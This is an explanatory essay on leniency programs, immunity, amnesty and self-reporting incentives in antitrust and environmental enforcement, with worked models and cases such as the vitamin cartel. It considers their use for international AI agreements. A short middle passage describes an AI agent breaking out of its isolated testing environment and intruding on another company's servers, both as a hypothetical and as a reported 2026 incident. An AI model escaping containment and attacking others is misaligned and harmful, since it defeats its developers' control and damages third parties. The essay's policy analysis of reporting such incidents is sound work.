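# Reduced penalties and immunity for self-reporting, and their use in international AI agreements

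## What it means to reward self-reporting

Self-reporting means telling an authority about one's own breach of a rule. Many enforcement systems reward it by giving a violator that comes forward promptly a smaller penalty than it would have received if caught, and sometimes no penalty. Competition authorities make this offer to members of price-fixing cartels, environmental agencies make it to polluters, and export-control and tax authorities have their own versions. Governments that broke a treaty have at times reported themselves in the hope of similar treatment. The authority gives up some punishment and hopes to get information that would otherwise have reached it late or never.

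One large example is the vitamin cartel of the 1990s. From January 1990 into February 1999, the world's main vitamin makers agreed on prices, divided sales among themselves and rigged bids for the vitamin mixes that food companies put into breakfast cereal. According to the Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999), Hoffmann-La Roche of Switzerland agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $500 million, then the largest fine the Department had obtained in any criminal case. BASF of Germany agreed to pay $225 million. Kuno Sommer, a Roche executive, accepted four months in prison for taking part in the conspiracy and for lying to investigators about it in 1997.

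Rhône-Poulenc of France had conspired with both companies but avoided criminal prosecution because it had cooperated under the Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Program. The Division's head of criminal enforcement said the company's information was what his staff had needed "to crack" the cartel. The Los Angeles Times (1999) listed Rhône-Poulenc's pharmaceutical company, Rhône-Poulenc Rorer, among the firms that settled with corporate buyers of vitamins that November, which suggests that leniency from prosecutors did not protect the company from customers' claims.

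The European Commission runs a similar scheme. In April 2025 it fined fifteen carmakers and their trade association about €458 million for a cartel in the recycling of old vehicles. Mercedes-Benz had revealed the cartel to the Commission and so avoided a fine of €35 million, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*.

### Sorting the devices

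The American and European schemes are both leniency programs, which are standing, published offers of a reduced penalty to violators that report themselves and cooperate. Rhône-Poulenc and Mercedes-Benz got immunity, a complete release from a stated penalty and the largest reduction such a program can give. Several other legal devices make it safer to find or report one's own violations, and people often use their names loosely. They differ in what the violator gets, who can get it, how long the offer stands, and whether the violator already had a duty to report.

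| Device | What it gives | Who can have it | How long it stands | Optional or a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency program | A smaller penalty, down to none | In cartel law, firms in order of arrival | Indefinitely | Optional |
| Immunity | Complete release from one stated penalty | In cartel law, only the first firm to report | As long as the program that grants it | Optional |
| Amnesty | Release from penalties for past violations | A whole class of violators | Until a closing date | Often late performance of a duty, such as declaring income |
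| Audit privilege | A bar on using the firm's own compliance audit as evidence against it | Firms that audit themselves | Indefinitely | Protects the audit whether or not the firm reports |
| Voluntary self-disclosure credit | A smaller penalty, or no prosecution | Every firm that qualifies | Indefinitely | Optional; a prior duty usually disqualifies |
| Safe harbor | A shield from a stated liability | Anyone who meets the conditions | As long as the law behind it | Either |

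A violator that reports itself usually gets a reduced penalty. The US Environmental Protection Agency divides a civil penalty into the money the violator saved by breaking the rule and a punitive part. Under the EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), known as the Audit Policy, the agency waives the whole punitive part for a firm that meets nine conditions. It waives 75% for a firm that meets all of them except systematic discovery, meaning that the firm found the violation by luck rather than through an audit or a compliance system. Suppose a plant saved $400,000 by putting off a filter and faces a punitive part of $1 million. If inspectors catch the violation, the plant owes $1.4 million. If the plant reports it, it owes $400,000 if it found the violation by audit and $650,000 if it found it by luck. The agency reserves the right to collect the $400,000 in every case, so that firms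 can't undercut law-abiding competitors by complying late.

Immunity also varies in what it covers. In the International Competition Network's *ICN Curriculum Project*, a training course for competition authorities, a European Commission official explains that the Commission's immunity covers only administrative sanctions on companies, because the Commission can impose no others. American prosecutors can also protect individuals from criminal charges. Under the current rules in the Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, the antitrust chapter of the federal prosecutors' manual, a company that reports before any investigation has begun gains this protection for its current directors, officers and employees, provided they cooperate. Someone in Sommer's position, but at the company that confessed, would stay out of prison. The rules also require the company to use its best efforts to repay the people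 it injured.

An audit privilege keeps a firm's audit of its own compliance out of the case against it, but doesn't change the penalty. Without the privilege, a firm that commissions an honest audit creates a document that prosecutors could use to convict it. EPA opposes such privileges and offers a weaker protection. It does not routinely ask for audit reports to start an investigation, but if it has independent evidence of a violation, it may demand what it needs to establish the facts.

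Confidentiality is the remaining reward. It reduces the harms a violator suffers once the facts are known, apart from the official penalty, such as damages suits, lost secrets and a worse reputation. Few of the schemes offer it outright, but their procedures can provide some of it. For example, the International Competition Network's course treats the choice between written and oral applications from cartel members as open, and an oral application leaves fewer documents for a later plaintiff to demand.

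Cartel programs grant full immunity only to the first firm to report. In Europe and many other places, firms that report later can still earn reduced penalties. US rules give leniency to only one company per conspiracy, and an applicant can secure that position with a marker, which holds its place in the queue while it gathers evidence. EPA does not consider the order in which firms report, so any number of polluters can qualify. The programs probably differ because cartel members share a secret and can be made to race one another to report it, whereas a firm that skimps on wastewater treatment usually has no partner to race.

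Offers to reduce penalties for self-reporting differ in how long they stand. The American cartel program has existed in its present general form since 1993, and firms plan around it. An amnesty is open for a limited time. It releases a whole class of violators, typically taxpayers with undeclared income, from penalties for what they did in the past, and the closing date gives them a reason to act now. American antitrust lawyers also use "amnesty" for the immunity that the first cartel member to report receives, but that immunity has no closing date and doesn't cover a whole class, so the two should have different names. A law with an expiry date is different again. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American businesses a safe harbor when they monitor their networks defensively in ways that wiretapping rules might otherwise forbid. It expires in December 2026, according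 to CNA, but that date was not meant to hurry anyone into reporting.

A company may not be rewarded for reporting a violation if it already had a duty to report it. Voluntary self-disclosure means a report that reaches an enforcement agency before the agency has learned of the violation. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first voluntary self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), a company that discloses, cooperates fully and repairs the harm faces no prosecution, fine or outside monitor, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as pervasive misconduct. *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity*, another law firm's analysis, quotes the policy's further requirement that the company had "no preexisting obligation to disclose". An earlier Department of Justice policy for the regional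 US Attorneys' offices listed regulations, contracts and previous settlements with the Department as possible sources of such an obligation.

EPA applies a similar rule to how a firm discovers a violation. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a firm gets no credit for a violation it found through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law already required.

Legislators who make reporting compulsory may therefore unintentionally cancel the reward for it, depending on how the rules are drafted. On the law firm's reading, the test in the 2026 policy is whether a company was obliged to disclose to the Justice Department itself, so a company that owed a report only to another regulator might still earn credit. But disclosures to regulators and civil agencies generally earn no credit under the policy, so a careful company would have to report to both the regulator and the department.

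The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* page describes the requirements and benefits of cartel leniency as distinct from those of the Department's later self-disclosure policies. For example, a cartel member can still win leniency after an investigation has begun, so long as prosecutors do not yet have evidence likely to convict it, whereas the 2026 policy requires disclosure before any imminent threat of exposure or investigation.

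### Whistleblower rewards and plea bargains

A whistleblower reward pays a person for evidence about a violation. The Antitrust Division set up such a program in 2025, which, according to Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report*, pays up to 30% of the resulting fine or recovery if that comes to at least $1 million. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) reports that the first award was $1 million out of a $3.28 million fine on a company that had rigged bids for used cars in online auctions. A reward can motivate someone who faces no penalty, whereas leniency helps only those who do face one. Competition lawyers often also call the first cartel member to confess "the whistleblower".

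Bounties for employees can also strengthen a company's incentive to report itself, because the company knows an employee might otherwise go to prosecutors first.

In a plea bargain, prosecutors already have a case, and the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence or a lesser charge than it risked at trial. Roche and BASF made this kind of deal. The Justice Department called their cooperation "nothing less than exemplary", but they cooperated only after Rhône-Poulenc's evidence had helped persuade them not to contest the charges. They were still convicted and paid $725 million between them. A plea is also less predictable than a published offer, because the parties negotiate it case by case and a judge can refuse it. The carmakers that admitted their part in the recycling cartel and settled with the Commission were in roughly the position of Roche and BASF, because the Commission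 already knew about the cartel when they confessed.

### Violations and incidents

A violation is a breach of a rule, for which a penalty is possible. An incident is a harmful or dangerous event, which may or may not involve a violation. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident and did not. (Prosecutors use "near miss" for something unrelated, a company whose disclosure narrowly fails to qualify for full credit.)

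The distinction between reporting a violation and reporting an accident hardly comes up in cartel law, because a price-fixing agreement is a violation from the first meeting and there is no separate event, such as an explosion or spill, to report. Every reward for self-reporting described so far that works by reducing a penalty assumes that there has been a violation, since otherwise there would be no possible penalty to reduce.

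Suppose a developer follows every law and standard that binds it while testing an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own, in an isolated computing environment. The agent finds a flaw in the isolation, gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's servers. This is clearly an incident, but it is not a violation by the developer, which broke no rule.

A leniency program offers immunity from fines, which does nothing for this developer because it faced no fine. The application does not fit its situation either. American cartel rules require "a confession of wrongdoing that is truly a corporate act", and a developer that has done nothing wrong could sign one only by creating a liability it did not have. It stays quiet because it fears a lawsuit from the other company, the loss of customers, and attackers learning where the flaw was. A safe harbor against lawsuits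 might address these concerns, and so might a promise of confidentiality.

The obvious fix is to create a duty to report. If a rule requires developers to report every breakout within, say, three days, then a developer that is still silent on the fourth day has broken the rule, and an authority can offer to reduce the penalty in exchange for a report. But this offer only helps developers that report late, since those that report on time face no penalty anyway. If it is too generous, it weakens the incentive to report on time.

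The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that no rule was broken. A developer whose agent has just broken into someone's servers will rarely be certain of its legal position. Computer-intrusion law, negligence and its contracts with customers might all apply, and its lawyers may disagree about each. Leniency therefore has some value to the developer, because a court might later find a violation. Leniency programs can cover such cases. EPA's Audit Policy, for example, covers disclosures of potential violations as well as actual ones, and does not require a firm to conclude first that it broke a rule.

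EPA's Audit Policy also gives no relief for violations that cause serious harm or may pose an imminent danger to health or the environment. EHS Daily Advisor reports that the agency has used this exclusion fewer than a dozen times, including once after a release that forced a community to evacuate and once after an employee's death. The exclusion is easy to defend, but an AI program that copied it would deny relief to a developer whose agent had done real damage outside the laboratory, which is the report an authority would most want to receive early.

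CNA reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More breakouts at OpenAI and other firms came to light later. The companies often took weeks or months to disclose them, and sometimes outside researchers found them first. An agreement between states on AI would get much of its information from these same firms, and from governments that may have their own reasons to keep a breakout quiet.

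## When confessing is cheaper than staying silent

A violator that is thinking of confessing has two costs to compare. Let F be the penalty it pays if the authority uncovers the violation, and let d be the discount for confessing, so that a confessor pays (1 − d)F. A discount of 100% is immunity. Let C be the exposure cost, meaning the damages suits, lost secrets and other harm that follow once the facts are known. A confessor pays C for certain. A violator that keeps quiet pays F and C together, but only if someone finds out, and p is its own estimate of the chance of that (the detection probability). If it cares only about expected cost, it reports when

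(1 − d)F + C ≤ p(F + C)

Suppose a company faces a fine (F) of $100 million and other costs (C) of $30 million, and estimates its chance of being caught (p) at 0.2. Staying silent costs it 0.2 × 130 = $26 million on average. Confessing costs $30 million even with full immunity, so no discount on the fine would make confession less expensive. If the company then hears that a former partner may report first, and raises its estimate of p to 0.6, the average cost of silence rises to $78 million. It could then confess and pay up to $48 million of the fine on top of the $30 million, so a 52% discount is enough to make confession no more expensive than silence.

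Rearranging the rule shows that the smallest discount that makes confessing worthwhile is (1 − p)(1 + C/F). Since a discount can't exceed 100%, none is large enough if p is below C/(F + C), or about 23% for this company. An authority with few inspectors could raise the fine instead, and at p = 0.2 a fine of 120 would make immunity just worth taking. But at p = 0.02 the fine would have to be 1,470, which may be more than the company owns. So a treaty body, like a national regulator, needs to be able to detect violations before it can rely on discounts.

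A violator's decision to confess depends on what it believes p to be, and the authority usually knows better than the violator how good its own evidence is. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) models an antitrust authority with this private information and finds that it may still obtain confessions.

An authority can also reduce C. American law lets a cartel's customers sue for three times their losses, and *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo's survey of the economics, describes a long-standing worry that these suits kept cartel members from applying for leniency. A 2004 statute cut the liability of successful applicants to the actual damage done by their own sales. Suppose the company's 30 is all triple damages, so that a confessor would owe 10 while a silent violator still risks the full 130. At p = 0.2, confessing with immunity now costs 10, while silence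 costs an expected 26, and even an 84% discount would be enough.

C also includes penalties from other authorities. Luz and Spagnolo point out in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing* that companies that rig bids for public contracts often bribe officials as well. Antitrust immunity may then not be enough, because confessing exposes the company to conviction for corruption. Suppose the bribery adds 50 to C and p is 0.4. Without the bribery, silence would cost 52 and a discount of 78% would be enough. With it, silence costs 72 and confessing costs 80 even with full antitrust immunity, so the company stays silent.

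### A discount that leaves deterrence unchanged

The standard economic argument for rewarding self-reporting comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They leave out exposure costs, so a violator reports if the reduced penalty is no more than the expected fine, pF. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 factories, inspects one in five at random and imposes a fine of 100 on any it finds dumping waste. The expected fine is 20, so the 100 factories that would save more than 20 by dumping do it.

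Now the regulator offers a fixed penalty of 20 to any factory that reports its own dumping. A factory that stays silent also pays 20 on average, so a penalty slightly below 20 is enough to make all 100 confess. Dumping still costs a factory 20, so deterrence is unchanged and the same 100 factories dump. The regulator doesn't need to inspect those that confess, so it inspects one in five of the other 900, which takes 180 inspections instead of 200. Its revenue is also unchanged, because it used to collect 100 from each of 20 factories and now collects 20 from each of 100.

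Self-reporting has a further benefit when factories dislike risk. They would rather pay a certain 20 than face a one-in-five chance of a fine of 100, and they might pay 25 to avoid the gamble. The regulator can then charge 25 to those that report themselves, which deters violations as much as before without anyone having to bear the risk.

Inspections have to continue, though, because factories confess only for fear of them. In the model every violator confesses, so all 180 factories that the regulator inspects are innocent. A real inspectorate that never found a violation would have trouble defending its budget, and if it lost that budget, violators would stop confessing.

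The discount in this example is 80%, or 1 − p. Discounts should therefore be larger where detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell apply this to criminal suspects, arguing that a suspect should get a large reduction for confessing before the police have much evidence and a small one for confessing once they have a good case. They thought the discounts offered in 1994 were often too small to make confession worthwhile.

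Confessions also cost money to process. Every violator now pays a penalty, instead of one in five, and the regulator has to collect each payment. With p at 0.2, the scheme saves money only if handling a payment costs less than a quarter as much as an inspection. Arun Malik independently reached a similar result for pollution control in a 1993 paper. Motta and Polo summarize his result in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (2003), writing that self-reporting lowers the cost of audits but raises the cost of imposing penalties, so whether it is worthwhile depends on which effect is larger.

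How much confessions save also depends on how the authority finds violations. Police watching a road for speeding have to be there whether or not some drivers confess, so confessions save almost nothing. But if the authority knows about the harm and is looking for the culprit, a confession ends the search.

Self-reporting can also limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, observes that firms that stay silent pay for a clean-up only if caught. If a regulator inspects one factory in five, four out of five silent polluters would leave their waste in the ground. If they all confessed, the regulator could have all of it removed, and sooner. However, the clean-up bill works like an exposure cost, because a firm that confesses is certain to pay it, while a silent firm pays only if caught. A regulator that requires a clean-up may therefore have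 to offer a bigger discount on the fine.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why so many violators still stay silent: the discount may be too small, some violators underestimate the risk or don't know that they have broken a rule, and others have good reason to think that nobody will find them. The last reason is the least puzzling, but I think it is the biggest problem for enforcement, because an authority has to publish one discount for violators with very different chances of discovery. In the factory example, an 80% discount attracts everyone whose p is at least 0.2, but those who have hidden their violations best stay silent.

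### The race to confess

The violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model act alone. Spagnolo writes that a lone criminal takes care to go unobserved, "so that nobody can betray him but his own mistakes". Cartel members can't do this because they have to meet, agree on prices and check that the others are keeping to them, so each collects evidence against the rest.

An authority can exploit this by giving immunity only to the first member that reports. Suppose companies A and B have fixed prices together, an investigation has begun, and each faces a 40% chance of conviction if neither reports. F is 100 and C is 30, as before. If only one reports, it pays 30 and the other pays 130. If both report on the same day, each is equally likely to be first, so each pays 80 on average. The table gives the expected cost to each company.

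| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A pays 52, B pays 52 | A pays 130, B pays 30 |
| **A reports** | A pays 30, B pays 130 | A pays 80, B pays 80 |

If B stays silent, A pays 30 by reporting and 52 by staying silent. If B reports, A pays 80 by reporting and 130 by staying silent. A therefore does better to report whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both report and pay 80 each, though they would have paid 52 each if both had stayed silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

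Before the investigation, with p at 0.2, silence costs each company 26 if the other is also silent, which is less than the 30 that immunity would cost. Neither has a reason to report as long as it trusts the other to stay silent. But if A thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that B will report, A's expected cost is lower if it reports. Spagnolo's models include this kind of risk. He finds that even modest leniency makes belonging to a cartel riskier, and that the effect is stronger when only the first reporter benefits.

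A reward can start the race to report even without any suspicion. Suppose the authority pays the first reporter 10 out of the other company's fine. Reporting alone then costs 20, less than staying silent costs even at p = 0.2. With a reward of 31 or more, a company would report even if it had no fear of detection. *Divide et Impera*, a theoretical paper on cartel leniency, concludes that the best program would give the first reporter all the fines the others pay, and that this could prevent cartels altogether with fines of limited size. Spagnolo adds that the reward must not exceed the other members' fines. Otherwise, cartels could form to collect it, with members taking turns to confess.

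A company that broke a rule by itself has no partner that might report it, so only inspectors, accidents and its own staff can raise p. Its staff may matter a good deal. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, argue that rewarding individuals, including a firm's employees, can deter collusion more effectively than reducing fines. According to Spagnolo, this is partly because the firm then has to make silence worthwhile for every employee who knows. That reasoning does not require a second company, so it should also apply to a lone polluter with a dozen employees who know about the discharge.

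The table covers a single decision, but real cartels last for years, and Motta and Polo model one that continues indefinitely. In their model, the authority reviews some industries in each period and needs either a confession or enough evidence of its own to convict. If it reviews one industry in five and proves its case without a confession three times in five, a silent cartel member faces a 12% chance of a fine and an expected cost of 15.6. Once a review begins, the chance rises to 60% and the expected cost to 78. Motta and Polo conclude that leniency has to be available after an investigation opens. Before then, a cartel that found price-fixing worthwhile at 12% has learned nothing new, so it has no reason to confess.

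They also find that a cartel member needs a bigger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's rule implies. Confessing interrupts the cartel for a time, so the member is sure to lose some profit that it might have kept by staying silent. If one ignores delays, their condition is the rule at the start of this section with the lost profit in place of C.

Spagnolo disputes the conclusion about timing. Motta and Polo assume that a member that undercuts the cartel's price can no longer be guilty of anything. In practice, it could still be fined for the years before. If leniency is available before any investigation, the member can undercut the others and report them on the same day, which makes cheating safer and the cartel harder to hold together. Motta and Polo acknowledge that members might confess early if the perceived risk changes or if new managers fear it more. I think Spagnolo has the stronger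 argument, because he drops an assumption that is plainly false.

It is less clear whether the race to confess works on companies that plan far ahead. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, models firms that choose how much to collude, where more collusion raises both profits and the chance of detection. He finds that leniency is ineffective if the firms are patient enough, and that it may even increase collusion.

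### Whether a discount makes violations cheaper

The obvious objection is that reduced penalties weaken the deterrent, because a company that knows it can confess later will count on the smaller penalty when it decides whether to break the rule.

This is true whenever a violator expects to pay less by confessing than by staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell avoid the problem by setting the two amounts equal. In the opening example, a company with p at 0.6 expects to pay 78 if it stays silent and pays the same if it confesses for a 52% discount, so the offer gives it no added reason to violate. With full immunity it pays only 30, and a violation that would earn it 50 becomes profitable. Discounts therefore weaken deterrence to the extent that they exceed what is needed to induce a confession. An authority that doesn't know each violator's p can't avoid giving some of them too large a discount.

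Cartel programs do offer full immunity, and Motta and Polo concede that this can encourage collusion. With the numbers used above from their model, each member of a cartel expects to lose 15.6 without leniency. If every member can get immunity once a review opens, each expects to lose only 6 (a one-in-five chance of paying 30). Motta and Polo conclude that an authority with the resources to prevent cartels through full fines shouldn't offer leniency. An authority with a smaller budget should, because confessions let it close cases quickly and open more of them, and the cartels it interrupts can outweigh the additional ones that form. If the budget is very small, the authority can't credibly threaten to convict, and leniency has no effect.

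Much of the loss disappears if only the first reporter gets immunity. In a two-member cartel, one then pays 30 and the other 130, an average of 80. With a one-in-five chance of review, each expects to lose 16, slightly more than the 15.6 without leniency. The expected loss is higher in larger cartels because more members pay in full. Motta and Polo preferred to offer everyone the same terms, but Spagnolo attributes this to their model's simplifying assumptions that any defection ends the cartel for good and that a defector can neither be convicted nor report the others. Members in the model therefore confess only when they have all agreed to, so a reward for being first has no effect.

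A lone violator is always first, so this doesn't help against a polluter. The authority can instead make confessors give up what they gained from the violation, as EPA reserves the right to do. If the gain was 40, a confessor with immunity pays 70 and can't profit from the violation. But a silent violator keeps the 40 unless it is caught, so the gain now discourages confession in the same way as an exposure cost. The lowest p at which immunity attracts a confession rises from 23% to 41%. Spagnolo describes a model by Alexander and Cohen with the same implication: offenders whose crimes earned little confess and hand over the money, while those who earned a lot stay silent and risk being caught.

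Another response is to refuse discounts to repeat violators. In Motta and Polo's model, cartels collude, confess when a review opens, and then collude again, and they can repeat this indefinitely because the discount is always available. A company that can get the discount only once can't plan around it like this. Spagnolo also finds that higher penalties for repeat offenders help leniency deter cartels, because a member that has cheated on the others can report them and so weaken any retaliation. But refusing the discount means a company has nothing to gain from confessing a second violation, so the authority has to find it without the company's help.

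Spagnolo and Paolo Buccirossi find that leniency can also help criminals enforce their bargains. Suppose a company bribes an official, who takes the money and then does nothing. The company can't sue, and without leniency it can't credibly threaten to go to the police, because it would face the full penalty itself. A reduced penalty can make the threat believable, so the official delivers. They find that this happens with moderate reductions but not with rewards. If reporting earns a reward, the official knows that the company may turn him in even after he delivers.

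## Immunity for the first cartel member to confess

*The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (Klawiter, 2019) traces the first leniency policy of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, from 1978, to a single deal. A prominent antitrust lawyer offered the Division evidence of a cartel it knew nothing about, and in return the Division declined to prosecute the company behind the offer or its executives. Klawiter, who worked at the Division before he began seeking leniency for clients, writes that the company lawyers who heard the policy announced laughed nervously when they realized it was serious.

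Under the US Antitrust Division's 1978 policy, a company that reported a cartel before any investigation had begun could escape prosecution, but prosecutors were free to refuse, so the company had to confess without knowing whether it would get immunity. The Division received about one application a year, and none led it to an international cartel or a large domestic one, according to a US government paper in the OECD's *Strengthening incentives for leniency agreements* (2022).

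In August 1993 the Division made immunity automatic for a company that reported before an investigation began and met the conditions. It also allowed a company to qualify after an investigation had begun, at prosecutors' discretion. When a company qualified automatically, so did every director, officer and employee who confessed with it and cooperated. Anne Bingaman, who ran the Division, said in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993) that "greater assurance to corporate counsel" should bring in more companies.

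Applications rose to more than one a month, according to *Status Report* (Hammond 2002), written when Scott Hammond was the Division's director of criminal enforcement. *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond 2004) put the increase at nearly twenty-fold. Both figures are the Division's own round numbers, and they measure applications, not convictions.

In *Fighting Cartels*, Hammond (2000) attributes much of the amnesty program's success to certainty about who qualifies: "Uncertainty in the qualification process will kill an amnesty program." To provide that certainty, prosecutors had to accept a number of applicants they would much rather have taken to court.

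Penalties rose in the same years, so the automatic grant can't fully explain the program's success. As of 1993, the Division had never obtained an antitrust fine as large as $3 million. According to Klawiter, many defense lawyers believed that no client would report its fellow cartel members while the law capped corporate fines at $10 million. In October 1996, the Division obtained a $100 million fine from Archer Daniels Midland, an American food processor, under another sentencing law that allows fines of up to twice the cartel's gain or its victims' loss. Klawiter thinks defense lawyers embraced the program at that point.

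The rule in the previous section helps explain why. A company with exposure costs (C) of $30 million has no reason to confess, even for full immunity, unless it thinks its chance of discovery is above C/(F + C), where F is the fine. That threshold is 75% with a fine of $10 million and 23% with a fine of $100 million. Hammond's list of what a leniency program needs includes severe penalties, a real fear of detection and predictable rules.

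Rhône-Poulenc, whose confession broke the vitamin cartel, benefited from the change that opened the program to companies already under investigation. By the time it came forward, the Division had been investigating vitamin makers for more than two years and had found price-fixing in smaller products such as choline chloride. Under the 1978 policy the company would probably have been too late. Hammond infers that it wanted to avoid a conviction and a heavy fine. Prison was probably not its main worry, because the executives responsible lived outside the United States and the extradition treaty with France did not cover antitrust crimes. The case suggests that leniency can work without the threat of prison, though Hammond believes a program without that threat will always attract fewer confessions, other things being equal.

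### From marker to final letter

The Division now calls its two routes to corporate immunity Type A and Type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| What the Division has when the company reports | No investigation, and no information from any other source | Possibly an open investigation, but not yet evidence likely to convict the applicant |
| How the Division decides | Automatically, if the company meets the conditions | It must also find that leniency would not be unfair to others |
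| Current directors, officers and employees | Immune if they cooperate | Immune only if the Division agrees |

A tip from an employee can disqualify a company from Type A, leaving it at best with Type B, which does not guarantee protection for its executives. The whistleblower rewards that the Division introduced in 2025 make such tips more likely. According to Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*, money and initial anonymity together make reporting to the Department more attractive than using an internal hotline.

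An application starts when the company's lawyer contacts the Division and asks for a marker. The lawyer has to name the client, describe the conduct in general terms and identify the product precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available. The company doesn't have to admit a crime at this stage. In *A Matter of Trust*, Powers, then a deputy head of the Division, encouraged companies to ask at the first hint of a cartel, even if they were unsure that a contact with a competitor had led to an agreement, because they could withdraw later. While one company holds the marker, no other applicant can get one for the same conspiracy. Hammond reports that a second company has sometimes called less than one business day after the first.

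A company may also be racing its own staff, who can apply for leniency as individuals. Hammond gives the example of a secretary who tells the company's top lawyer that she has faxed draft price sheets to a competitor for her boss. If the company fires the boss and keeps quiet, the boss or the secretary may go to the Division first. Individuals apply less often than companies, and Hammond measures the value of the individual policy by how many companies apply because of it.

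The lawyer then makes a proffer, outlining what the company knows and can prove. Around 2000, the lawyer's account and some incriminating documents could be enough to reach the next stage. Powers says prosecutors now almost always ask to interview several witnesses too, so the process takes longer.

Once the Division has enough information, it issues a conditional letter promising not to prosecute if the company meets its conditions. The letter can leave out an employee who may not cooperate, and who must then negotiate separately. The company must hand over documents wherever they are and make its witnesses available until the last prosecution ends. Prosecutors may also ask employees to help with covert work, such as recording a call. The company must use its best efforts to repay its victims. An applicant keeps the terms in force on the day it received its marker, according to the Department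 of Justice.

The Division normally issues the final letter after the investigation and any resulting prosecutions have ended, and it can withdraw its promise until then. Powers says it has done so only once, against the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen. According to Klawiter, the Division believed Stolt-Nielsen had given it incorrect information about when the company left the cartel. He lists the case among the disputes that damaged defense lawyers' trust in the program.

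The Division refuses leniency to a company that coerced another into the cartel or was "clearly" its leader or originator. Under the Department of Justice's 1993 *Corporate Leniency Policy*, this conduct automatically disqualified a company only from the route for companies that reported before an investigation. On the other route, prosecutors considered it when deciding whether leniency would be unfair to others. The current rules disqualify such companies from both routes.

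Excluding a cartel's organizer from immunity prevents it from escaping punishment while the companies it recruited pay fines, an outcome few people would want. But the exclusion also removes the organizer's main reason to share its evidence, and it is likely to have some of the best. The other members then have less reason to fear that the organizer will report them.

Under Amnesty Plus, also called Leniency Plus, a company that was too late to get immunity for one cartel and is negotiating a plea can report a second, unrelated cartel. It gets immunity for the second and a further discount on its fine for the first. In 2002 the Division had about 30 grand juries investigating suspected international cartels, and Hammond writes that more than half of these investigations had started with evidence from an inquiry into a different industry.

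Hoffmann-La Roche passed up a chance to cooperate in this way. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to fixing the price of citric acid and paid $14 million. Prosecutors told it about their secret vitamin inquiry and invited it to help, but the company and its executives denied knowing of any vitamin cartel. Two years later it agreed to pay its record fine. As a leader of that cartel it might not have qualified for immunity, but it could have offered its evidence before Rhône-Poulenc did.

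Amnesty Plus can also favor large companies that took part in many cartels. In the auto parts investigations of the 2010s, a few major companies made repeated deals in exchange for evidence about many separate markets. Klawiter reports that smaller companies resented this, and that some alleged the large ones had coerced them into the cartels.

In April 2022 the Division made the conditions stricter. The 1993 policy required a company that discovered its part in a cartel to end its participation promptly. The company now has to report the cartel promptly. It must also improve its compliance program and remedy any harm that repayment doesn't cover. US officials gave the OECD an example of such a remedy from a case outside the leniency program, in which a cancer-treatment company that had divided up a market with a competitor agreed not to enforce its non-compete clauses for four years.

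The officials argued that a company that keeps quiet and hopes nobody will notice doesn't deserve leniency, and that early reports give investigators a better chance to work in secret. But a company that has already kept quiet for a year may conclude that it no longer qualifies, which leaves it much less reason to confess.

These conditions were still in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors in January 2026, and in August the law firm Daeryun Law's guide, *What Is the DOJ Leniency Program?*, listed the same sections as the governing rules. Under the manual, a company that finds a cartel at a business it is buying gets a presumption against prosecution only if it reports before the purchase closes.

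### Reductions for later confessors

According to the International Chamber of Commerce's manual for leniency applicants (ICC 2022), companies that confess to the European Commission after the first one get a reduced fine only if they supply evidence of "significant added value", meaning evidence that materially strengthens the case. Many programs offer 30–50% off the fine to the first company that brings new evidence, 20–30% to the second and up to 20% to the rest.

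In the EU, a company's band depends on when it supplies evidence that meets the standard. Suppose company B applies in March with a few hotel receipts, and company C applies in April with minutes of the cartel's meetings. If only C's evidence meets the standard, C gets the higher band. The Commission sets the exact percentage when it closes the case, based mainly on how useful each company's cooperation was.

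Graded reductions give the Commission more than one source of evidence, but they also make it safer for a company to wait. In the previous section's two-company example, a company beaten to the authority paid the full fine, so company A did better to report once it saw more than about a 7% chance that B would. If A could still get half off for coming second, being beaten would cost it 80 instead of 130, and A would stay silent until the chance of B reporting reached about 14%.

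Despite its winner-take-all reputation, the American system also lets a company that comes second plead guilty and get a smaller fine. Powers says that the reduction depends on the value of the company's cooperation as well as its timing. In the cartel for graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, the first company to come forward paid no fine, the second $32.5 million, the third $110 million and the fourth $135 million. American fines also depend heavily on each company's sales, so the order of arrival may explain only part of the difference. Unlike the Commission's bands, the American discount is negotiable, and a company that pleads guilty still gets a criminal conviction.

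Shortly before Powers spoke, the Division had begun allowing some companies to avoid even the conviction. A company with an effective compliance program may qualify for a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps its promises. Critics feared that companies would wait to see whether anyone caught them. Powers replied that requests for markers had held steady so far and that, unlike leniency, a deferred prosecution agreement doesn't protect employees or limit damages.

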